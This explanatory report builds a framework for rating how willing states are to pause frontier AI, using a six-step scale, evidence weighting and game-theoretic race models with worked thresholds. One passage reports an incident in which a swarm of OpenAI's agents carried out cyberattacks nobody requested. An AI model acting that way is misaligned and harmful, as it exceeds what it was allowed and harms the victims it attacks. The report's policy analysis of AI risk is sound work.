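# What makes states willing to pause frontier AI: a framework for comparing countries

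## What it means for a state to be willing to pause AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building their successors. Very few organisations do that work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes companies in the United States and China as "far and away the global leaders", and the four that dominate the argument about slowing down are all American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A developer trains a model by running data through thousands of specialised chips, sells access to the model and starts on the next one. Many of the leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every economically relevant field.

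Many researchers warn that people could lose control of such a system, and this worry led to proposals to stop or slow its development. Companies can adopt these proposals voluntarily, but only a government can bind every developer on its territory and negotiate with other governments about theirs. The success of these proposals therefore depends largely on how much each government is willing to restrict development.

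### What a pause, a moratorium and a slowdown each stop

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI beyond a stated limit, with conditions for resuming. A moratorium is a pause imposed by law or international agreement. A slowdown, which its supporters also call pacing, deliberately reduces the speed of development without halting it. Under all three, people can keep using the AI they already have.

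How much AI development a pause stops depends on where its limit is set. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, proposed that laboratories train nothing more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Other AI work would continue, and developers would turn to making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

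Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter limit, defined by computation. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of how much computation goes into a model). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some existing models already exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because these produce more capable models from the same computation. And it would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored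 facilities.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, sets the limit by capability instead. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this sort of pause as a game in which both countries stop advancing capabilities and continue safety research. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret effort could reach the frozen frontier. In the paper's worked example, voluntary cooperation holds for 18.9 months. Different terms would give a different figure, but Plan A needs cooperation to last five years. A government could sign sincerely and still have good reason to leave within two years.

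Under a slowdown, training never stops. In the best-known plan of this kind, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asks that companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and build safeguards, and that outside evaluators confirm it. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations explains that the industry prefers this to a pause because people in it believe that any technology that can be invented eventually will be, and they hope to slow development just enough for safeguards to be ready in time. That argument works against an indefinite pause, but it is much weaker against a pause with an end date.

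### From the open letter to the essay

The March 2023 letter called for a pause that was public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories kept training models. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed that statement, which did not require them to stop any of their work.

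The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, changed the target by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift the prohibition only once most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supported developing it. These two conditions replaced the minimum number of months named in the 2023 letter. The Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, including those of people as politically different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

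Readers disagreed about what the Statement would stop. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it as a call for a "moratorium". Russell, who signed it, told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thought no reasonable implementation would much affect AI development for the next few years. On that reading, a government could have endorsed the Statement in 2025 without stopping work at any laboratory.

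Those few years now look short. By July 2026, the leading developers believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need, though they did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had also made joint action a condition in June, when it suggested that a slowdown might help if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, as Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported.

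Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026 because AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. In the same months, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident named after one of the victims, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

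He also wrote that researchers could make good use of a pause in 2026. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra months.

All four of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Governments now had to take positions too, and early on President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The industry did not ask for a pause that weekend. Amodei's first essay ruled out a halt to training, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that November, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

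### Willingness, ability, wisdom and wishes

Pause-willingness is how far a government would go in accepting a pause, under stated conditions and at a stated date. The definition includes conditions because a government may refuse to pause alone but agree to pause if its rival does too. It includes a date because positions change. In three and a half years, Amodei went from dismissing a slowdown to leading the campaign for one, and a government can change its position faster than that after an election.

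A state can be able to pause AI but unwilling to. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they add that the political will does not exist. A willing state might also fail to pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether American companies' international subsidiaries and contractors would hamper a US government that had already decided to shut down dangerous development.

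Whether a state is willing to pause is separate from whether a pause is a good idea, so a rating of willingness is neither praise nor criticism. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That estimate might persuade someone that pausing alone is not worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether Washington would do it. In their game-theoretic study, Roussel and colleagues make the more general point that states decide according to the costs they perceive, which may be far from the real ones.

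The most damaging confusion is between own restraint, meaning limits a state accepts on development inside its own borders, and restraint of others. Nearly every government would like its rivals to slow down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* sets out three routes to a global halt: the United States could stop first, all countries could stop together, or the United States could force the others to stop before it did. A president who favoured the last route could sincerely call for a halt while giving up nothing for the time being. Amodei's programme also includes some restraint of others, since he wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which limit what China can build but not what American laboratories can. When an official calls for restraint, it helps to ask whose development would be limited.

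### A six-step scale

The scale below runs from refusal to a pause already in force. Each step has one sign an outsider can look for. A capability threshold, in step 2, is a level of AI ability that triggers action once reached, such as the ability to automate AI research.

| Step | The government's position | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejects limits on the pace of development | An official statement or vote against any such limit |
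| 1 | Accepts safety rules only | A rule that makes developers test, report or undergo audits and leaves their speed alone |
| 2 | Supports an international body that could act at capability thresholds | A signature on a text that endorses such a body and that power |
| 3 | Would pause if rivals verifiably did | A written offer to halt its own developers that names the rivals and accepts inspection at home |
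| 4 | Would pause alone for a limited time | A public commitment to a halt with an end date and no condition about rivals |
| 5 | Has paused in law | A statute or decree in force that forbids training beyond a stated limit |

The line between steps 3 and 4 has a counterpart in Roussel and colleagues' model of a two-state race. The model has two thresholds for each state, both based on how much harm the state expects from AI that escapes control, relative to the benefit of winning safely. Above the "cooperation threshold", pausing is the state's best choice as long as the rival pauses too. Above the higher "unilateral break threshold", pausing is best even if the rival keeps racing. A state between the two thresholds is conditionally willing, which is step 3. Most of what the laboratories' leaders said in 2026 was conditional in the same way, although they were talking about a slowdown. Axios'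 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up their statements as a consensus that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary and that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

Step 4 has advocates, though it sounds fanciful. *America First*, a commentary on the employees' statement, raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI unilaterally because, it argues, no other country can produce a frontier model. On this argument, the case for a global agreement assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States. How long a country could pause alone without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which is why step 4 says "for a limited time".

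States may not take these steps in order. A government that distrusts international bodies might skip step 2 and still be ready for step 4, so a rating should give the highest step for which there is a sign and mention any gap below it. Speed limits are also hard to place. A government that wrote Amodei's plan into law would go beyond step 1 by limiting the pace of development, but it would fall short of step 3 because it wouldn't halt anything. It would be better to describe such a policy in words than to give it a number.

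Besides the step, a rating needs a separate entry for whether the state has any frontier development to pause. *America First* counts one frontier country and The Cairo Review counts two, but the answer also depends on where the limit is set. A ban on training anything stronger than today's best model would interrupt projects in very few places, while a ban at 10²⁴ operations would also affect less advanced developers. The practical test is whether a halt at the limit under discussion would stop a project that exists or has funding. Without this entry, a country with no AI laboratory could pass a ban, score 5, and appear to be giving up more than any other state.

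### How to weigh the evidence

Governments rarely announce which step they are on, so a rating has to be based on what they say, sign, enact and fund. These deserve different weights because some require a government to give up more than others. Evidence is informative to the extent that a willing government would produce it and an unwilling one would not.

Speeches are the weakest evidence that a state is willing to pause. They are easy to make, the next minister can disown them, and speakers have interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised this concern about Amodei, whose company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slower race. Amodei's essay promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He may be sincere, but an observer who wants to know what he would give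 up has to look at other evidence, such as the evaluators Anthropic agreed to admit. The same goes for states, since a leading state may like a freeze because it preserves its lead, and a trailing state may like one because it gives it time to catch up.

Signed texts count for more, because breaking a public promise to other governments has consequences. But they vary enormously, and their titles are a poor guide to their contents, as the dispute over whether the 2025 Statement was a moratorium showed. The important terms are who must stop, at what limit, for how long, and who may inspect. Inspection clauses are especially good evidence of willingness. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its members accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have found expensive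 or an affront to their sovereignty, which the paper attributes to the strength of their belief in the danger. A government that opens its own data centres to a rival's inspectors accepts similar burdens.

Laws are stronger evidence of willingness than signed declarations, because they bind the state's own companies and stay in force until repealed. Budgets are the best check on all the other evidence. A pause needs inspectors, chip tracking and people who can distinguish one kind of computation from another, and a government that intends to pause will start paying for these. If a government signs a declaration on restraint in the same year that it subsidises a national effort to reach the frontier first, the subsidy is the better guide to its own restraint, at least until the declaration can be used to stop the project.

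### When a signature costs nothing

An example with invented figures shows how much the separate entry matters. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to restrain its own developers, and then the state signs a call for a pause. If the state has a large frontier industry, signing is awkward, so a willing government might sign 90% of the time and an unwilling one 10% of the time. The signature then raises the observer's estimate that the state is willing from 50% to 90%. If the state has no frontier industry, a willing government might sign 95% of the time and an unwilling one perhaps 90% of the time, because there is nothing at home for the text to stop. The signature then raises the estimate from 50% to only about 51%. Other figures would give the same pattern, as long as willing governments are much more likely than unwilling ones to sign in the first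 case and only slightly more likely in the second.

A government that is unwilling to pause AI signs a call for a pause because it benefits if others stop. Roussel and colleagues call loss of control over a superintelligent system a public cost, one that falls on the developer and everyone else alike. A state that isn't developing frontier AI shares that risk but has little prospect of sharing the gains. It therefore has an interest in asking developers to stop, whether or not it would pause a frontier laboratory of its own. Because it has no such laboratory, nobody can observe what it would do.

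Such signatures still show what a government wants from others and whether it would back an international body, which is all that step 2 requires. Signing can also commit a country to more than it appears to. Under the rules that Scher and colleagues drafted, even a country with no AI laboratory would have to put its larger chip clusters under monitoring and give up the option of a national project later. The monitoring would be a real burden for a country that hosts big data centres. A general call for restraint includes no such obligations, and this difference matters for interpreting the declarations that governments signed in September and November 2026.

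### Four factors behind a state's position

Four factors plausibly affect where a state falls on the scale. The first is its capability position. Whether it is ahead at the frontier, close behind or not competing determines what it would lose by halting and which states it would have to fear. The second is national power, the military, economic and supply-chain means by which a state protects itself and influences others. This affects how badly it would fare if a rival reached superintelligence first, and whether it could make others comply with a pause. The third is domestic institutions, which determine whose agreement a leader needs before accepting a pause and how hard it would be for a successor to undo one. The fourth, historical experience, is the least precise. A country that has lived through a nuclear accident, given up a weapons programme or come to believe that caution once made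 it fall behind may interpret the same evidence about AI quite differently from its neighbours.

No published framework appears to rate individual countries in this way. The nearest is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which suggests treating the most important nations as rational actors, quantifying their beliefs about AI's risks and benefits and their chances of developing advanced AI first, and estimating how much they would value each feature of an agreement. It assumes that the signatories see the risk in much the same way, as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. That is reasonable for designing a treaty among states that already want one, but it leaves out the differences that a comparison of countries must explain. The model by Roussel and colleagues does let the capability gap and the perceived cost of disaster vary, but it covers only two states and treats each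 as a single decision-maker with no legislature or history. The four-factor framework combines this game theory with research on nuclear and environmental restraint and the record of what governments have said and signed. Nobody has tested the combination statistically.

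## Capability position: how a lead or a lag changes the choice

In the game-theoretic model that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, a state with a comfortable lead is the easiest to bring into a pause and the state behind it is the hardest, even though a leading state gives up the most by halting AI development. This result depends on the assumption that a pause preserves the lead. If the laggard can use the pause to catch up, the leader becomes at least as reluctant as the laggard.

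### The race as a game

The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or pause. A racing state takes ordinary precautions, which correspond to a safety level, s, of 0.85, so if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state halts for a time to make its system as safe as possible, which raises s to 1. It may still be the first to build superintelligence, in which case there is no chance of catastrophe.

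Each state ends up with one of three outcomes. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins without catastrophe, is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, ranging from 0 if it makes no difference who wins to 1 if the winner takes everything. W depends on national power, the next factor. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whichever of them caused it. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so a C of 1 puts catastrophe as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

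The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and economic size into one number. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ measures uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. In the formula, though, somebody always wins, and σ only controls how much a given lead matters. With σ at 0.2, equal states each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.2 gives the frontrunner 73%.

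A state that races while its rival pauses moves faster, because precautions take time. In the model, this multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^B, where the boost B is (1 − s)/σ. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.2, B is 0.75 and the odds roughly double, so a state that races while an equal rival pauses has a 68% chance of winning. This advantage is equivalent to 0.15 of extra lead, so a frontrunner that is 0.2 ahead would still have a 56% chance of winning if it paused alone.

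### When each state pauses

If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.2 both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races instead, it wins 68% of the time, but 15% of those wins are catastrophes, so racing is worth 0.5773 − 0.1019C. The two options are equally good when C is 0.76. When C is higher, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does.

Pausing alone is harder to justify. When both states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning to 32%, but it also lowers the total risk of catastrophe to about 10%, because it would now be safe if it won. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above 2.16.

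The same reasoning works for unequal states. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state joins a pause (the cooperation threshold) when

C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and pauses alone (the unilateral break threshold) when

C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

The value of q is 1 − P for the frontrunner and P for the laggard, so the two formulas give four thresholds. The −1 at the end represents the prize, which a careless winner loses in the catastrophe. One line in the published derivation of the second formula has a sign error, but the formula follows from the payoffs.

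| State | Lead (Δ) | Winner's advantage (W) | Joins a pause if C exceeds | Pauses alone if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Frontrunner | 0.2 | 1 | any C | 0.70 |
| Laggard | 0.2 | 1 | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Frontrunner | 0.2 | 0.7 | any C | 0.19 |
| Laggard | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 2.24 |

The frontrunner joins at any C because it will probably win anyway, and racing would mostly put that win at risk. The laggard is more willing to take risks because it will probably lose anyway.

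Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race and no other outcome is stable. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. As C rises, two equal states move from Preemption to Trust at 0.76 and to Safe Harmony at 2.16. When the lead is 0.2, they move from Preemption to Subversion at 0.70 and to a stable mutual pause at 1.57. They skip Trust because, with these settings, it disappears once the lead exceeds about 0.12.

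This affects what diplomacy can do. In Trust, inspections and reassurance may be enough, because both states already want the mutual pause. In Subversion they achieve little, because the laggard races precisely when it knows the frontrunner will pause. The laggard's payoff has to change, and the table shows one way this can happen. Suppose C is 1 and the lead is 0.2. With W at 1, the laggard's threshold is 1.57 and it races. If W falls to 0.7, perhaps because the frontrunner credibly promises to share the benefits, the threshold falls to 0.80 and the laggard pauses.

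Confidence about who will win makes a pause harder. For equal states, halving σ to 0.1 raises the threshold for joining a pause from 0.76 to 1.59 and the threshold for pausing alone from 2.16 to 8.86, because extra speed then has a larger effect on who wins.

For anyone who takes extinction seriously, most of these numbers are low. A government that accepted the 15% risk and gave catastrophe a C of 10 would pause alone in every row of the table. Governments are still racing, so presumably they don't accept that risk estimate, give catastrophe a lower C, or don't think about the choice in this way. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. The institutes at least cost money. The rest is evidence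 that concern is spreading, but none of it requires a government to limit its own developers.

### Whether a pause preserves the lead

The frontrunner's enthusiasm for a mutual pause depends on keeping its lead. Suppose the laggard could use the pause to draw level, while the frontrunner would keep its lead of 0.2 if it raced. Joining the pause is then worth only 0.5 to the frontrunner, the same as if the two had started as equals. Racing against a paused laggard gives it an 85% chance of winning. With W at 1, the frontrunner joins only if C exceeds 1.75, which makes it slightly harder to persuade than the laggard was at 1.57. A leader should therefore prefer pauses that freeze everyone's position to pauses that let others catch up. That would explain why a leading state might offer restraint but insist on keeping its export controls.

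Even if both countries comply with a pause and the capability gap stays the same, the lead gives less protection over time if computing power keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind, with computing power doubling every six months. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that remained paused. After a year of mutual pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative, but the direction follows from the growth in computing power. The leader has less and less time to notice cheating and respond, so its willingness to stay in a pause should fall even if nobody cheats.

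In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm continuously adjusts how fast it develops AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety research. In the cooperative outcome, the leader stops or slows until its rival catches up, and then both move at the pace of safety research. The leader accepts this because it keeps its profits only if there is no disaster, and because its rival will also slow down once they are level.

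A leader will not agree to slow down if it expects its rival to keep racing. In one of the paper's examples, a narrow leader facing a rival that never slows gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by holding back until the rival draws level. That small difference is enough to make the leader race. Of the two outcomes, racing by both firms and cooperation, only racing is stable when the risk is low. When the risk is high, racing by both firms is no longer stable. In the middle range both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. So even a leader that would lose its lead might agree to slow down, provided it believes the follower won't use the opening to pass it.

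### The other assumptions

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk by judgement from a wide range of estimates. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while experts in an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. A higher risk makes states much more willing to pause together but less willing to pause alone. At 5%, equal states join a pause above a C of 1.21 and pause alone above 1.70, while at 30% the thresholds are 0.29 and 3.06. States become less willing to pause alone because the model uses the same number for danger and speed, so a more reckless rival is also a faster one. If racing became more dangerous without becoming faster, both thresholds would fall.

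The model also unrealistically assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, but dropping this assumption changes the result less than might be expected. If a pause only cut the risk to 5%, the threshold for evenly matched states to join would rise from 0.76 to 0.87, assuming that the smaller difference in precautions also gave the racing state a smaller boost.

Roussel and colleagues use a single C for both states, but governments disagree about how bad a loss of control would be and how likely it is. The model is easy to adapt because each state compares its own C with its own threshold. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and W is 1, and the frontrunner has a C of 0.5 while the laggard has a C of 2. Each would then join a pause if the other did and race if the other raced, so the game is Trust again. If the two values are swapped, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. The two states can therefore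 reach an agreement when the laggard is the more worried one, but not when the frontrunner is. A country profile has to consider capability position and concern about AI together.

Adding competitors generally raises the risk of disaster. In the original model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), any number of teams can trade safety for speed. In one version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If hostility is fierce and skill matters moderately, the chance of disaster in that version is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that gave up safety for speed is then unlikely to win.

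Finally, the race ends when one state wins. A frontrunner that pauses alone therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe, because if it wins, the laggard never builds its own riskier system. If the laggard would carry on even after the frontrunner won, pausing alone does less good and the threshold for it should be higher.

### Where other race models disagree

The two models' results differ partly because they make different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gets 1 for succeeding, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity and cannot exceed 1. Even the most hostile team therefore considers disaster no worse than defeat, which means C is 0 in the notation of Roussel and colleagues. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead makes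 the leader safer in both models, but the danger a race can reach differs. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while the risk from a racing state in the newer model never exceeds 15%.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure, and both states cut safety to the minimum. The paper's reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. That may well describe how some governments think. But the paper doesn't show that a race is unavoidable, because its measure of security leaves out the risk of an AI disaster. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root, of the US research institute RAND, adds cumulative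 existential and systemic risks to a race game and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

A second RAND model disagrees about whether pausing alone does any good. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two identical countries a choice between a baseline and an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most work. The first country to build it gets A, and the second gets B. If one accelerates and the other doesn't, the cautious one finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The result depends on one comparison:

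(0.5 − x)(A − B) compared with c.

If the left side is larger, each country accelerates no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people picture the AI race. If c is larger, there are two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both accelerate. With an x of 0.32, as for equal states in the worked example above, and a prize gap of 1, the two sides are equal when c is 0.18.

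Neither case includes a country that holds back alone, because that country would still suffer the full harm c once anyone else accelerated, and would probably lose the race as well. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the risk depends on how the winner behaved, so a cautious state that wins has prevented a disaster. Both assumptions are reasonable for some risks. Abraham and colleagues count war between great powers and the misuse of AI to make weapons among the harms of acceleration, and one country's caution might not prevent those. If the main danger is that the first superintelligent system escapes control, the risk depends heavily on who builds it and how carefully.

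The model treats countries as equally capable, so it doesn't show how a gap would affect their choices. In a repeated version, each round may produce AGI, and countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation can last if joint caution brings greater benefits than joint acceleration during those rounds and AGI is probably still far off. As AGI gets closer, the interim benefits matter less and the prize of AGI matters more, so an agreement that holds in the early years may be much harder to maintain just before AGI arrives.

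Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a race makes great-power war, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy more likely, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint, and lack of trust stops them. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives the same result for two states that are nearly level and sufficiently worried. When one state is well ahead, however, the model shows that the laggard may race even if it trusts the frontrunner completely.

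That disagreement looks smaller once we consider how much a laggard gains by racing. A threshold shows which option is better but not by how much. With W and C both at 1, a laggard that is 0.2 behind gains about 0.04 by racing against a paused frontrunner. A laggard that is 1.0 behind gains only 0.003, since it will almost certainly lose either way, so a modest bribe or penalty should be enough to stop it. Similarly, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one possible bribe, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap is in a middle range.

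### What rivals know about the gap

States act on the capability gap they believe exists, and race models differ on whether knowing the actual gap makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest and that information usually adds danger, because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extended that model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and got a more mixed result. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety to win, or that they are far apart and compete less.

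Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead is. Public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when small leads decide the race, and safer when luck plays a larger part. In their illustration, the two are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of 6. Their measure of decisiveness plays the role of 1/σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues, so the σ values used above, 0.2 and 0.1, correspond to 5 and 10, on either side of that point. The two settings aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nobody can assume publishing the gap will make a race safer.

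Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a false belief drove the missile race. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly, although it was actually in the lead. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. The same could happen with AI if a government believed inflated claims about a rival's laboratory.

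### States outside the race

Most countries are neither frontrunner nor laggard. Roussel and colleagues leave them out, but the same payoffs can easily be extended to them. A country with no chance of winning gets the loser's payoff, 1 − W, if the winner was careful, and suffers its share of the catastrophe, C, if the winner was careless. A pause by the racing states removes a 15% risk of losing that payoff and suffering C, so it is worth 0.15 × (1 − W + C) to the bystander. If W and C are both 1, that is 0.15. The value is positive for any country that fears a loss of control at all, and the bystander gives up nothing to get it.

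If capability position were all that mattered, nearly all countries outside the race should favour a pause by others. But the model leaves out the benefits of better AI, which a pause would delay. A country that expects cheap medicines or faster growth from foreign AI would lose something by waiting, and the less it fears catastrophe, the more that loss matters.

The other complication is dependence on foreign models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The paper concludes that access to frontier AI is becoming part of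 national cyber defence and that the producing state can withdraw it within days.

Dependence could lead a country to support a pause or to oppose one. A pause would stop the most capable systems from getting further out of its reach and stop attackers from getting stronger ones. But strict limits on training might prevent it from ever building its own system, leaving it dependent on the states that already have one. For most countries, the option of building their own isn't worth much. Woodward and Rogoyski report that staying at the frontier costs between two and three and a half times as much each year as the year before, and they consider training at the leaders' pace out of reach for small and middle powers. A few richer countries, or a group that pools its resources, might value the option more, and they are the outsiders most likely to object to strict limits.

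### How to measure a country's position

The gap in the model has no units, so a rating needs a measure that outsiders can observe. The usual one is lag, the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts China around seven months behind the United States. *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, uses six months, from the AI Futures Project's proposed range of four to eight.

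Other, similar-looking figures measure catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. Scher and colleagues gave the nearest Chinese company six months to catch up, while *Agreements Have a Clock* gives 12 months for a follower with a six-month lag. The longer figure assumes that about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, so the follower slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped and there is less left to absorb. Nobody has measured that share directly. It comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the 12 months is a starting assumption, not an independent finding.

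Estimates also differ because the gap depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski describe open models in general as comparable to the leading closed ones, but the British and American government testing institutes found a large gap in cyberattack skills that month. In tests on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Estimates of the gap in the same month could therefore reasonably differ depending on whether they focus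 on commercial products or cyber weapons. Such comparisons also cover only the best open Chinese model, and a Chinese company may have a stronger one it hasn't released.

Unreleased models are the biggest problem, because nearly all published comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Suppose, with invented figures, that the public gap is seven months, that the leader's laboratories hold new models for five months before release, and that the follower's hold theirs for one. The real gap is then 7 + 5 − 1, or 11 months. If the follower holds its models longer than the leader does, the real gap is smaller than the public one and could be zero. When Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026, a comparison of the models available that week would have misleadingly shown the American lead shrinking, though nobody in the United States had lost any capability.

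Hidden AI systems also make governments less willing to pause. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, neither firm will hold back if the delay exceeds a certain length. A government that suspects its rival of keeping a much stronger system secret may therefore refuse to pause, even if the suspicion is wrong.

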